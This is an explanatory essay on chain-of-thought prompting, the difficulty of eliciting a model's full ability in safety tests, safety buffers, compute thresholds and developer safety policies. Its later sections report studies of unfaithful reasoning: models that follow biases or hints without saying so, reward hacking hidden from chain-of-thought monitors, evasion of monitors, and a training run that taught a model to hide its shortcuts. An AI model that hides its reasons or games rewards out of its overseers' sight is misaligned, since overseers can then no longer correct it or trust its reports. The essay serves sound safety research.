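Forcing an answer can also change a score for reasons unrelated to reasoning. The model that left "10 × 3/2" unfinished had nearly solved the problem. One Qwen model's score on MATH-500 rose from 36.2% when it was asked for an answer to 50.7% when the evaluator started the reply for it, although it seldom wrote any working in either case. The 16.0 points for Qwen4-Max are therefore an estimate of what written steps contribute, and they include some formatting effects.

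Which gain to use depends on the decision. A company deciding whether to add "Let's think step by step" to its prompts should use the 2.7-point gain, while the 16.0-point gain is closer to what a researcher needs to judge how much the model relies on writing out its reasoning. The distinction matters more now that three leading developers no longer let users switch off reasoning in their flagship models. An evaluator can now get a direct answer from these models only by asking for one or by writing the start of the answer for the model.

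The 2022 results probably survive this criticism, because Wei's team had shown their models examples with bare answers, and in the new tests five such examples cut the share of long answers on GSM8K from 43.7% to 4.0%. The later finding that chain of thought helps most on symbolic tasks also held up. Within BIG-Bench Hard, chain of thought improved scores on symbolic tasks by 14.5 points more than on language tasks when compared with requested answers, and by 18.2 points more when compared with forced answers. Claims about which models benefit most are less certain. When Ariel's team compared chain of thought with requested answers on MATH-500, larger models gained more than smaller ones in seven of eight model series, but this was true in only four when they compared it with forced answers.

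### Whether progress sped up

Reasoning models produced a jump in scores. A new technique can raise scores once and leave them growing at the old rate, or it can also give developers something new to improve, so that scores continue to grow faster than before.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one scale called the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to its *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, the best score rose by about 8 points per year before April 2024 and about 15 per year after that.

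METR measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In the original data, the longest horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that growth in this measure accelerated by 40% in October 2024. A 40% acceleration would shorten a seven-month doubling time to five months, and the horizon would grow about 5.3-fold a year instead of 3.3-fold.

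To test whether the apparent acceleration was real, Epoch AI also fitted several curves to past data, including straight lines and accelerating ones, and checked how well each predicted data not used in the fit. *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures (the index, the time horizon and a combination of mathematics benchmarks), so progress probably did speed up.

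The cause is harder to establish. Epoch AI says reasoning models seem to be responsible. It finds that the best index score has risen by 14 points a year since they appeared in September 2024, while the best score among models that don't reason has risen by 6. But developers have put their best people and most of their effort into reasoning models, so progress in other models is a poor guide to how fast scores would have risen without reasoning models.

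The timing also fits imperfectly, because the index seems to have accelerated in April 2024, five months before o1-preview came out. That date is estimated from a small number of record-setting models and could easily be off by five months. If it is right, something else must have started the acceleration, such as larger budgets, better training data or other uses of reinforcement learning. These explanations overlap with the one based on reasoning models, which are themselves a product of reinforcement learning and expensive to train.

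Some of the acceleration may come from how it was measured. Epoch AI warns that its estimates from before 2023 are very uncertain, and if the early trend was steeper than estimated, the change in 2024 was smaller. METR had measured how long humans take on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or longer, and estimated the times for the rest. It notes that its trend depends somewhat on the mix of tasks.

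Even if reasoning models are the cause, the faster pace might not last. The index rose by 6 points between o1-mini in September 2024 and o1 three months later, as much as models without reasoning gained in a year. Developers can expand reinforcement learning very quickly while it uses a small part of their computing budget, but not once it uses a large part. Since o1-mini, the index has risen by 14 points a year with no sign of slowing, but that period is short.

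### Inference compute in forecasts

The forecasters who underestimated progress on MATH in 2021 had only direct-answer scores to extrapolate. Today's trend lines come largely from models that reason at length, so they already include the benefit of written steps. They also reflect growth in the computation used per answer, and forecasters have to decide how much of that growth to expect in future.

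Which of o1's three AIME results to use depends on what is being forecast. A forecast of the best score any system will reach, which Steinhardt's contest asked for, should have counted the 93% from 1,000 chains. A forecast of what an ordinary user would get should have started from 74% or less, because OpenAI generally tested o1 at its maximum setting for inference compute.

Some researchers now separately track what models can do with and without written reasoning. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates that GPT-5.5, then among the best models, had a time horizon of about three minutes without writing out its reasoning. This horizon for frontier models doubled about every 373 days, with a 95% interval from 167 to 691 days. If that trend continues, the horizon will reach about 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030.

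By comparison, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours on METR's software tasks, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. The two figures come from different kinds of task, and models can also use tools on METR's tasks, so the hundredfold gap does not isolate the effect of written steps. Even so, a gap this large suggests that written steps still matter.

In the same post, the author started from the five-hour figure in early 2026 and noted that the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Because recent growth might have been faster, the author raised the median forecast to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15, and within weeks considered this too low. Small differences in the assumed growth rate change the forecast substantially. Starting from five hours, the horizon reaches about 16 hours after one year if it doubles every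 seven months, 26 hours if it doubles every five, and 40 hours if it doubles every four.

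## Allowing for undiscovered techniques in safety tests, 2023 to 2026

In 2023 Bowman pointed out that researchers discovered GPT-3 could do chain-of-thought reasoning only several months after OpenAI had made the model widely available. Hobbyists had found this sooner but hadn't measured it. Grade-school arithmetic is not dangerous, but if the hidden ability had been one that safety tests are meant to catch, such as helping someone make a weapon, the tests would have missed it and the model would already have been in use.

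A pre-release test gives only a lower bound on a model's ability, because a failure shows only that the techniques the testers tried did not work. Testers can't determine the model's full ability by looking inside it either. According to Bowman, as of early 2023 no technique could satisfactorily lay out the knowledge or reasoning behind a model's output. A cautious developer has to estimate how much better the model might do with undiscovered techniques.

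### Measuring a technique in training compute

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, tried to give such estimates a common unit. They reviewed post-training enhancements, meaning techniques that improve a model after its main training run, from written steps and voting to web browsing. Ten extra points on a mathematics test and ten on a test of general knowledge may not represent equal progress. They therefore asked how much more training compute would have produced the same improvement, and called the answer the compute-equivalent gain. It takes four steps to calculate:

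1. Measure the performance of a model trained with compute C, without the enhancement.
2. Measure its performance with the enhancement.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute that a model would need to reach the second score without the enhancement.
4. Divide C′ by C.

Ideally, the developer has trained every model in the comparison with the balance of size and data that makes the best use of its compute.

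Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own; for chain of thought, they used PaLM results published by Wei's team. Google trained all three sizes of PaLM on 780 billion tokens, so their training compute was proportional to their parameter counts. On the GSM8K word problems, the 62-billion-parameter model scored 9.6% with direct answers and 29.9% with written steps. The 540-billion-parameter model, trained with about 9 times as much compute (540/62), scored 17.9% with direct answers. Written steps therefore helped the smaller model more than a ninefold increase in training compute, so on these figures the true compute-equivalent gain should be higher than 9.

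Davidson and colleagues estimate from the worked examples in the prompts that written steps also increased the compute needed to answer a question by up to 10 times. However, PaLM 540B needs about nine times as much compute per token as PaLM 62B, so the smaller model with written steps used roughly as much compute per question as the larger one without them. In that comparison, the smaller model scored 12 points higher, and it had taken a ninth of the compute to train.

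The gain varied widely between tasks:

| Task | Compute-equivalent gain of written steps |
|---|---|
| GSM8K and MAWPS word problems | about 9 |
| Judging sentences about sports | about 9 |
| Joining last letters, names as long as the examples | more than 67 |
| Joining last letters, longer names | more than 9 |
| Other mathematics and commonsense tests | smaller |

The figure of 67 comes from PaLM 8B, which gained more from writing out steps than from scaling up to 540 billion parameters. The gains from other techniques varied as much. Putting worked examples in the prompt helped as much as increasing training compute more than 26 times on one collection of language tests, but only about twice on two others. Most of the techniques in the review matched the effect of more than 5 times the training compute on at least one benchmark. Any fine-tuning they needed typically took less than 1% of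 the original training compute.

### Problems with the measure

The PaLM scores also show that this measure is unstable. At 8 billion parameters, written steps slightly lowered the GSM8K score, so the gain was below 1. At 62 billion, it was at least 9. Google had no PaLM larger than the 540-billion-parameter model to compare it with, so the gain at that size has to be extrapolated. The direct-answer score rose by 8.3 points between the 62-billion and 540-billion models. If every further ninefold increase in compute added another 8.3 points, a model answering directly would need about 26,000 times the largest PaLM's compute to match its 56.9% score with written steps.

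The figure of 26,000 is a poor measure of how useful written steps are, because it mostly reflects how little extra training improved direct answers. Davidson and colleagues had a similar problem with Minerva, the mathematical version of PaLM. On the MATH competition problems, extrapolating this way gave a gain of 1,700 for Minerva's extra training and 1.2 million once they included voting. They concluded that some of these estimates were implausibly high. The measure fails when an enhancement lets a model do something no plain language model can, such as browse the web.

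Even the estimate of 9 is probably too high. Google had trained the largest PaLM on too little text for its size, and a better-trained model would have given more accurate direct answers. In an appendix, Davidson and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation with later models of 52 and 175 billion parameters, which they expected to be better trained. They drew a line through the direct-answer scores at the two sizes and used it to estimate how large a model answering directly would have to be to match the smaller model with written steps.

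On seven of eight datasets, the gain was only between 1.2 and 2. On the eighth, a set of algebra questions called AQuA, it was a meaningless 0.05, because the larger model gave worse direct answers than the smaller one and the line therefore sloped downwards. Yet writing out steps raised the larger model's AQuA score by more than ten points. Most of the other seven datasets cover general knowledge or common sense, where Sprague's team later found that the technique helps little. The low estimates may therefore reflect the choice of tasks as much as the better training.

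The published estimates are biased upward because researchers tend to test a new technique where it works well, and because Davidson and colleagues usually kept the highest value they could calculate for each benchmark. They have little confidence in any single estimate, but think the estimates together show that inexpensive techniques can improve performance as much as a 10- to 100-fold increase in training compute would. This seems reasonable for mathematics and symbolic tasks, but their appendix suggests a much smaller gain on tests of knowledge.

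### Safety buffers

Davidson and colleagues recommend that safety testers use the best enhancements available and still treat the result as a lower bound. Developers could then add a safety buffer by starting precautions at a lower level of ability than the one they consider dangerous. If a later technique makes the model more capable, the model should still fall short of the dangerous level.

Evaluators can build in a buffer by making a test easier to "pass". Under its 2023 policy, Anthropic counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in 10% of its attempts, and considered the danger threshold met if the model passed half of the tasks. A 10% success rate can still be dangerous because someone who can try 20 times has an 88% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9²⁰), if the attempts are independent. Later training can also make occasional successes routine, as reinforcement learning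 did for reasoning models.

GSM8K is a harmless example of how large a buffer may need to be. Suppose a developer had decided in 2021 that any model able to solve 50% of the problems required precautions, but tested only direct answers. With a 10-point buffer, precautions would have started at 40%, and none of the models that Wei's team tested would have triggered them. The largest PaLM scored above 50% with written steps but only 17.9% with direct answers. To catch it, the developer would have needed a buffer of more than 32 points, which nobody could have justified from the evidence available in 2021.

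A buffer can also be expressed in training compute. Suppose models become dangerous at 10²⁶ operations if nobody finds new techniques, and future techniques will improve models as much as multiplying their training compute by some factor. Precautions should then begin at 10²⁶ operations divided by that factor.

| Gain from future techniques | Precautions begin at |
|---|---|
| 2 | 5 × 10²⁵ operations |
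| 9 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations |
| 67 | 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations |

All three gains are estimates for chain-of-thought prompting, and they move the starting point by a factor of more than 30. Techniques the testers used don't count towards the buffer, because the score already includes their gains. Gains from several new techniques probably don't multiply. Davidson and colleagues suspect diminishing returns when people combine techniques on the same task, but had too little data to check.

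A few people have tried to work out a better number. In *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, Eli and Joel tried to forecast compute-equivalent gains for use in risk assessments, but they warn that the work contains a lot of guesswork and was meant as background for experiments. METR has published an outline of research that could inform the size of a "safety margin" for AI agents.

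### What the rules require

METR's elicitation guidelines are meant to shrink the buffer by getting more out of the model during the test. Under these guidelines, testers should use whichever available fine-tuned version or scaffold performs best. They should also fix "spurious" failures, the ones that are easy to fix, but they don't always have time. In 2024 METR had about ten days to work on such failures in o1, and could not confidently put an upper limit on what the model could do. Small changes to the scaffold were still producing substantial gains when time ran out, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable.

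The developers' own policies and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI all deal with the problem in some form:

| Rules | Margin for later improvement | Retesting |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | No fixed size; a test result counts as a lower bound | As elicitation techniques change |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, February 2025 | An alert threshold below the dangerous level | Regularly, with no fixed interval |
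| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, October 2024 | No fixed size; an informal forecast of further gains | After a fourfold rise in effective compute, or six months of better fine-tuning and elicitation |
| EU code of practice, July 2025 | An "appropriate" margin that the developer chooses | Updated report at least every six months for the most capable models |

In Anthropic's policy, effective compute is training compute adjusted for better algorithms, an idea close to compute-equivalent gain. Google DeepMind had also set numerical testing intervals in its first framework, in May 2024. It aimed to run new tests after every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning, but dropped both intervals in the 2025 version.

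OpenAI's framework contains the most specific rules on elicitation. Its testers use the best scaffolds available and a version of the model that rarely refuses dangerous requests, and they should fine-tune the model if OpenAI plans to release its weights. The EU code is the most explicit about the margin, and requires developers who sign it to allow for improvements after the assessment and for the possibility that testers failed to bring out the model's full ability. None of the four sets a numerical margin for undiscovered techniques.

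Anthropic has since moved further away from fixed rules. Version 3.0 of its policy relies on flexibility and a "strong argument", according to the commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, and the company can change the contents at any time. Anthropic now publishes a report on the risks from its models every three to six months (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns in latest AI risk*, 2026), which gives it a regular chance to consider new techniques.

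*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a dispute over this change. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, objected that the new policy abandons Anthropic's unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if it can't give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. The dispute matters for buffers because an early warning only helps if the developer acts on it.

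### Training-compute thresholds

Some laws use training compute to decide which models need extra scrutiny. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53, a 2025 transparency law for frontier AI developers, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ and counts later fine-tuning. Such thresholds are easy to apply because a developer can estimate the compute before training begins, without testing the model.

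Compute thresholds account poorly for techniques discovered later. Davidson and colleagues put GPT-3.5's training at roughly 2 × 10²⁴ operations, a fifth of the EU threshold. With a technique worth a ninefold increase in training compute, such a model would do as well on some tasks as an unenhanced model trained with 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the threshold. The thresholds don't count the computation used to run a model, so the technique wouldn't change the model's measured total.

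Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on the duties of a developer if the modification uses more than a third as much compute as the original training. Most of the enhancements in the 2023 review used less than 1% as much. Davidson and colleagues concluded that rules for large training runs should come with rules for enhancements and deployment.

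The thresholds are still useful, mainly as a way of choosing which models to examine more closely, and the Commission can also designate a model that is below them. But an exemption that was justified at a model's release may no longer be justified two years later.

### Improving a model after its release

An experiment from early 2025 shows how little data and computing an improvement can take. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model that Alibaba had released for anyone to download, on 1,000 questions with long written solutions. This took 26 minutes on 16 graphics processors, or about seven processor-hours.

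They then controlled how long the model reasoned. Whenever it ended its reasoning early, the software replaced the end marker with the word "Wait", which often led the model to check its work. The scores below are for one attempt per question.

| Benchmark | Original model | After fine-tuning | With "Wait" as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 26.7% | 50.0% | 56.7% |
| MATH-500 | 84.0% | 92.6% | 93.0% |
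| GPQA Diamond | 49.0% | 56.6% | 59.6% |

AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the extra gain from "Wait" amounts to two more correct answers. The gain from fine-tuning is harder to dismiss because it appeared on all three tests. Alibaba had trained its Qwen2.5 models on up to 18 trillion tokens, which would take about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations for a model of this size. The seven processor-hours of fine-tuning added less than a thousandth of one percent to that.

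The example is limited as evidence about the most capable models, because the written solutions came from one of Google's Gemini models, which reasoned better than Qwen did. Someone who wants to improve the world's best model this way has no better model to take solutions from, though a year later they probably will. In January 2025, DeepSeek used the same approach on a larger scale. It trained a Qwen2.5 model of the same size on about 800,000 examples, mostly reasoning from R1, and the model scored 72.6% on AIME.

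People have continued to find untapped ability in fixed models. McFadyen's team did so in 2026 with larger token budgets, and Brauer's team did so with filler text. Asking for written steps might have worked even better than filler, so the filler result raises the estimate of what a model can do without written steps more than the estimate of its best performance.

By contrast, when METR tried better prompts and tools on GPT-4, the gains were smaller than those from OpenAI's own post-training and not statistically significant, according to PulseAugur's *METR measures post-training enhancements on GPT-4*. OpenAI's post-training had already improved the model's performance as an agent by 26 percentage points, about as much as moving from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. These results suggest that outsiders may find it hard to add much once a competent developer has fine-tuned a model.

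Both results can be right. Alibaba had also fine-tuned its Qwen model carefully, but not to write the long chains of reasoning that *s1* added. METR's adjustments to GPT-4 improved a familiar kind of agent. A small buffer may therefore cover better versions of known techniques, while a new kind of technique could require a much larger one.

A developer can respond to a new technique if its model is available only through its own service. Davidson and colleagues suggest watching how customers use the model, limiting how often they can call it, and switching off particular features. They think such monitoring could reduce the need for a buffer, which would then mainly have to last until the next test.

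None of this works once the weights are public, because the developer can't withdraw them and anyone can fine-tune a copy to remove its safeguards. The buffer then has to cover every technique people will find for as long as they use the model. But by the time people find later techniques, newer models will often be more capable than the old one, including models used for defence. Improving the old model then adds less danger, unless the better models are closed and well protected.

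### A low-risk judgement that rests on limited ability

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is a recent example of a safety assessment that depends heavily on what a model cannot do. It covers three kinds of catastrophic risk, which *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* lists as misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research and development, and chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's argument about misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developers' intentions, starts with the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Anthropic acknowledges that these capabilities might be stronger than it believes and that relevant abilities might change suddenly with scale.

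METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

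The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions.

A judgement of this kind is vulnerable to the problem GPT-3 illustrated. An argument that a model is safe because its abilities are limited could suddenly fail if someone finds a better way to use the model, whereas a safeguard may still work. Anthropic can retest its models and change how people use them, which gives it an advantage over a developer that publishes its weights. That advantage depends on whether tests would detect any new ability, which the METR researchers doubted.

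Saturated tests create a related difficulty in assessing automated research. Anthropic's warning threshold is a doubling of the pace of AI progress from before AI began to speed it up. In August, Anthropic judged that its models had not reached the threshold, but was less confident than before, as SiliconANGLE reports. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company's best task-based tests had saturated. Once models solve nearly all the tasks in a test, their scores no longer show how much more they could do, and too few points remain for a margin measured on that test.

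METR had already questioned this part of Anthropic's case in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the February 2026 edition. It concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk was very low. METR had much more access to non-public data for its November 2026 *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

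These two conclusions are compatible, because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger. But Anthropic and a well-informed reviewer could disagree, months later, about whether the models had crossed the early-warning threshold, which is less reassuring. Anthropic had also updated the threshold since its previous report. There can be good reasons for that, but a buffer protects less if a developer can revise the level where it starts.

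### Objections to buffers

Using no buffer means assuming that nobody will improve on the techniques used in the test, and the history of chain of thought is good evidence against that assumption. It doesn't establish how large the buffer should be, since it is a single case and people remember it because the gain was so large. The estimates also make any particular size easy to call arbitrary, because a developer who wants a small buffer can cite the gains of 1.2 to 2 on later models, and a critic who wants a large one can cite 67.

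Developers could make the choice less arbitrary by applying each year's new techniques to their models from one, two and three years earlier. This would show how much scores on the tasks that matter for safety typically rise after release. Davidson and colleagues similarly suggest tracking how compute-equivalent gains grow over time. Such a record would be of little use for predicting a rare, large discovery, but it would provide a defensible minimum.

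Buffers can also lead to precautions that turn out to be unnecessary, such as delaying a useful model or restricting who can use it. METR (2024) tried to avoid being overly conservative for this sort of reason. A company that holds back while its competitors release similar models may lose money without making anyone much safer. These drawbacks are larger than the cost of the tests, which is small compared with the cost of training. METR designed its example protocol for a small team with a budget of a few million dollars, whereas Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of about $50 million for the compute used to train GPT-4.

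The burden a buffer places on developers depends on what they must do when a model reaches it. If the only option is to cancel the release, even a modest buffer is hard to justify on weak evidence. Developers can begin with milder measures, such as closer monitoring, more frequent tests or better protection of the weights, and keep stricter ones for models that come closer to the dangerous level. For a model behind an API, this makes the burden of a generous buffer fairly light. A developer who plans to publish the weights has fewer intermediate options and can't correct a mistake afterwards, so the case for a large buffer is strongest there, even though delay is also a greater burden.

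## Written reasoning as safety evidence, 2023 to 2026

A chain of thought puts part of a model's computation into text that people can read. Testers can use this text as evidence of why a model failed or whether it was trying, which a score alone doesn't show. Safety researchers therefore hoped that the technique would make capable models easier to oversee, because a person, or a second model acting as a monitor, could read the steps and intervene before the model did any harm.

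People often confuse faithfulness with monitorability. A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. A model is monitorable if an overseer can tell what it is doing. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests new models, defines monitorability in its *Technical primer* (2026) to cover a system's actions and outputs as well as its reasoning. A model can be monitorable even if its chain of thought is not entirely faithful, because the chain can leave out much of what led to an answer and still reveal a plan to cheat.

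### Influences that went unmentioned

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) gave models a bad reason to choose a particular answer and checked whether that reason appeared in the models' written reasoning. In one version, the researchers reordered the options in the worked examples so that the right answer was always (A). In another, the user said they thought a certain option was correct. The researchers tested GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 on 13 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard.

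When the bias pointed to a wrong answer, accuracy with chain of thought fell by as much as 36 percentage points. The models wrote plausible arguments for these wrong answers. Of 426 explanations that supported a biased answer, only one mentioned the bias.

In one question, the model had to judge whether the sentence "Wayne Rooney shot from outside the eighteen" is plausible. Normally it wrote that Rooney is a footballer and that shooting from outside the 18-yard box is part of football. After a series of examples in which the correct answer was always (A), it wrote that "eighteen" probably meant a yard line in American football or golf, and chose (A), implausible.

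The chain of thought left out the bias, which was the most important influence on the answer. The text may still have had an effect, if the bias determined which argument the model wrote and that argument then determined the answer.

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer. They cut chains off partway, or inserted a mistake and let the model continue from there. If the answer stays the same despite these changes, the model probably didn't need the chain to reach it. The results varied greatly across the eight multiple-choice tasks. The answer given after written steps differed from the direct answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA's algebra questions, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions.

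On most of the tasks, larger models' answers depended less on their written reasoning. A model that can answer a science question in one pass will give the same answer even if someone corrupts its written steps, so the result is better evidence of which questions need those steps than of whether models disguise their reasons.

### Hints for reasoning models

There was some reason to expect better safety evidence from reasoning models. When an ordinary model is prompted to write out its steps, they are part of its reply, which training pushes to look helpful and harmless. Developers usually reward a reasoning model only for its final answer, not for its chain of thought. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, point out that the chain may therefore contain things that training discourages in the answer, including an intention to misbehave.

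In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) asked models the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain option. If a model switched to the suggested answer, the researchers checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%.

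Researchers trained a model in six settings where a hint pointed to a wrong answer that earned the reward. The model learned to exploit the hint on more than 99% of the questions, but in five of the six settings it mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

How bad these rates are depends partly on how often a model misbehaves. If each instance independently has a 25% chance of being revealed in the chain of thought, an overseer who reads the chains from ten instances has a 94% chance of detecting the misbehavior at least once (1 − 0.75¹⁰). If the chance per instance is 2%, the overseer's chance is only 18%. Real instances are probably not independent, because a model that leaves something out once is likely to leave it out in similar situations, so both figures are probably too high.

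A more basic limitation is that following a hint takes almost no reasoning, so the model didn't need to write about the hint, and the tests measured only whether it tended to. Korbak and colleagues make this criticism of faithfulness tests in general, saying that most use simple questions and don't separate a model's tendency to write out its reasoning from its need to do so.

### Text as working memory

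Korbak and his 40 co-authors, who include researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, based their case for monitoring mainly on need. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. The most serious harms, such as sabotage that has to escape notice, require a lot of planning and reasoning.
2. A transformer can't carry out a long enough series of dependent steps without writing some of them down.
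3. By default, models write in ordinary language and use words much as people do.

If all of this is true, a model that attempts something seriously harmful will have to put some of its reasoning where an overseer can read it. Korbak and colleagues caution that the written reasoning might look innocent while the incriminating part stays inside the model. They also leave open whether the worst harms require difficult reasoning, especially as people start to trust AI systems with high-stakes work, where one simple action could do great damage.

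Reading models' chains of thought had already proved useful in practice. Models that exploited a flaw in their training had written phrases like "Let's hack" in their chains, and monitors that read the reasoning caught misbehaviour that monitors of actions alone had missed. Reading chains also helped testers notice when a software bug had caused a failure, or when a model's reasoning suggested that it might be in a test, which is very useful for deciding whether a low score reflects low ability.

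However, the researchers thought this could be fragile, and listed ways developers might lose it. A lot of reinforcement learning on final answers could make chains drift away from readable English. Rewarding the chain itself, for example for being short or inoffensive, could make it a worse guide to how the model reached its decision. Rewarding the final answer might have a weaker form of the same effect, since the same weights produce both the chain and the answer. Developers might also adopt designs that reason in internal states instead of text.

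Korbak and colleagues recommended that developers measure monitorability, publish the results and take them into account, for instance by going back to an earlier version of a model if its chains of thought become less readable during training. They didn't think developers should always protect the chains, because some kinds of training on the reasoning might make models safer.

### From written to readable

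The theorems on serial computation support the claim that a model must write something, but they don't establish whether anyone can understand it. The model in the proof by Li and colleagues would write a string of yes-or-no values. An overseer would learn almost nothing from this string, even though it would contain every intermediate result.

Chains of thought are readable because a model spends most of its training, before any reinforcement learning, predicting text that people wrote, which rewards it for using words as people do. Later training could erode this. R1-Zero's reasoning mildly eroded in this way and became hard to read, but it was still recognisably in human languages at the end of training. Models' use of human language seems fairly durable under ordinary reinforcement learning, though developers now use far more reinforcement learning.

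A developer can change a model's design so that it no longer needs to write out its reasoning. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) proposed measuring how much unwritten reasoning a design allows. Their measure, opaque serial depth, is the length of the longest computation a model can do without passing through something readable, such as a written token. In a standard transformer, it is proportional to the number of layers.

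Using this measure requires a rule for what counts as readable. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026), from Redwood Research, gives one. Roughly, a written step counts if the model first learned to produce that kind of output by imitating human material, still uses only the tokens it learned that way, and has not since been rebuilt to treat those tokens as some other kind of data. Passing along a blend of several tokens doesn't count, for example, because nothing in human text corresponds to a blend.

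The rule deliberately ignores the effects of reinforcement learning, so a chain that training has turned into gibberish still counts as readable. This makes the measure a poor guide to whether an overseer understands a particular model, but it lets a developer calculate a planned model's depth before training it. Sheffield and colleagues find that depth has grown slowly in recent models with public weights. Scaling up ordinary transformers would probably continue this slow growth, but designs that carry internal states forward from token to token could increase depth enormously.

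Even perfectly readable reasoning can omit a harmful decision. Suppose a model spends five hours repairing a program and at one point decides to fake a test result. The repair needs thousands of written steps, but the decision may need none, so an overseer could read an accurate account of the repair without finding any sign of the decision. Whether the text reveals the harmful part of the reasoning therefore depends on how difficult that part is, and it may be much easier than the whole task.

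### Ability without written steps

Measurements of what models can do without written reasoning therefore put a rough limit on how much reasoning could go unseen. Greenblatt's questions about linked facts showed this ability growing in late 2025, and Redwood Research later estimated that GPT-5.5 had a time horizon of about three minutes without written reasoning.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, did far better. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates its time horizon without written steps at between 8 minutes and 1 hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. UK AISI had estimated about 30 minutes, based on mathematics alone.

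At the earlier trend's rate of one doubling every 373 days, going from 3 minutes to 15 would take about 2.4 years, and going from 3 to 40 would take about 3.8 years. Reaching 15 minutes would take more than a year even at the fast end of the published range, one doubling every 167 days. The trend's data ended in April 2026, only about five months before Astra's release.

The new estimate is shaky, as the researchers stress. To find a time horizon, they fit a curve of success rate against task length and find the length at which success falls to 50%. Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of their 37 benchmarks, and they had few long tasks that it would fail, so the curve was almost flat.

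| How the researchers fitted the curve, short-answer tasks | Estimated horizon |
|---|---|
| All real benchmarks | about 2.5 hours |
| Real benchmarks plus ten imaginary ones with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, on which Astra scores zero | about 19 minutes |
| Only real benchmarks that Astra had not nearly solved | about 9 minutes |

One reader asked what justified assuming a score of zero on the imaginary tasks. The researchers replied that Astra already did badly on some much shorter puzzles. It solved 31% of the sudokus and 15% of the KenKen number puzzles. But it also followed chains of up to ten lookups without a mistake and solved 77% of the competition mathematics problems. An average over such uneven results doesn't describe any particular kind of task very well. The estimate also depends on reliability, falling from 19 minutes to about a minute and a half for tasks that Astra gets right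 80% of the time.

It is hard to know what a horizon of this length means for safety. A commenter on the estimate argued that even four minutes of human thought is enough to consider whether to misbehave, and that a model can do this any number of times during a long task. Another thought that, if the company was competent, 15 to 60 minutes was still too short for real long-term planning or for evading good monitors, but found the trend extremely concerning. I would also put more weight on the trend if the report's evidence for it didn't come largely from one model.

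Astra's result also shows that the limit on depth is loose. Sheffield and colleagues report that, after people raised concerns about Astra's design, OpenAI's chief scientist said the depth of the company's latest models was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If so, most of the growth in unwritten ability must have come from using the layers better, including their capacity for parallel work, and little from adding more of them. Unwritten ability can therefore grow even if the design stays the same. A depth limit still rules out very long serial reasoning, but models can evidently do much more within it than anyone had measured a year earlier.

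### Google's accidental penalty

In October 2026, Google gave an unusually clear example of how training can make a chain of thought less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts, a form of reward hacking, was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on a small training run that was not part of any released model. Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often related terms appeared, fell by 61% during training, while features of the solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

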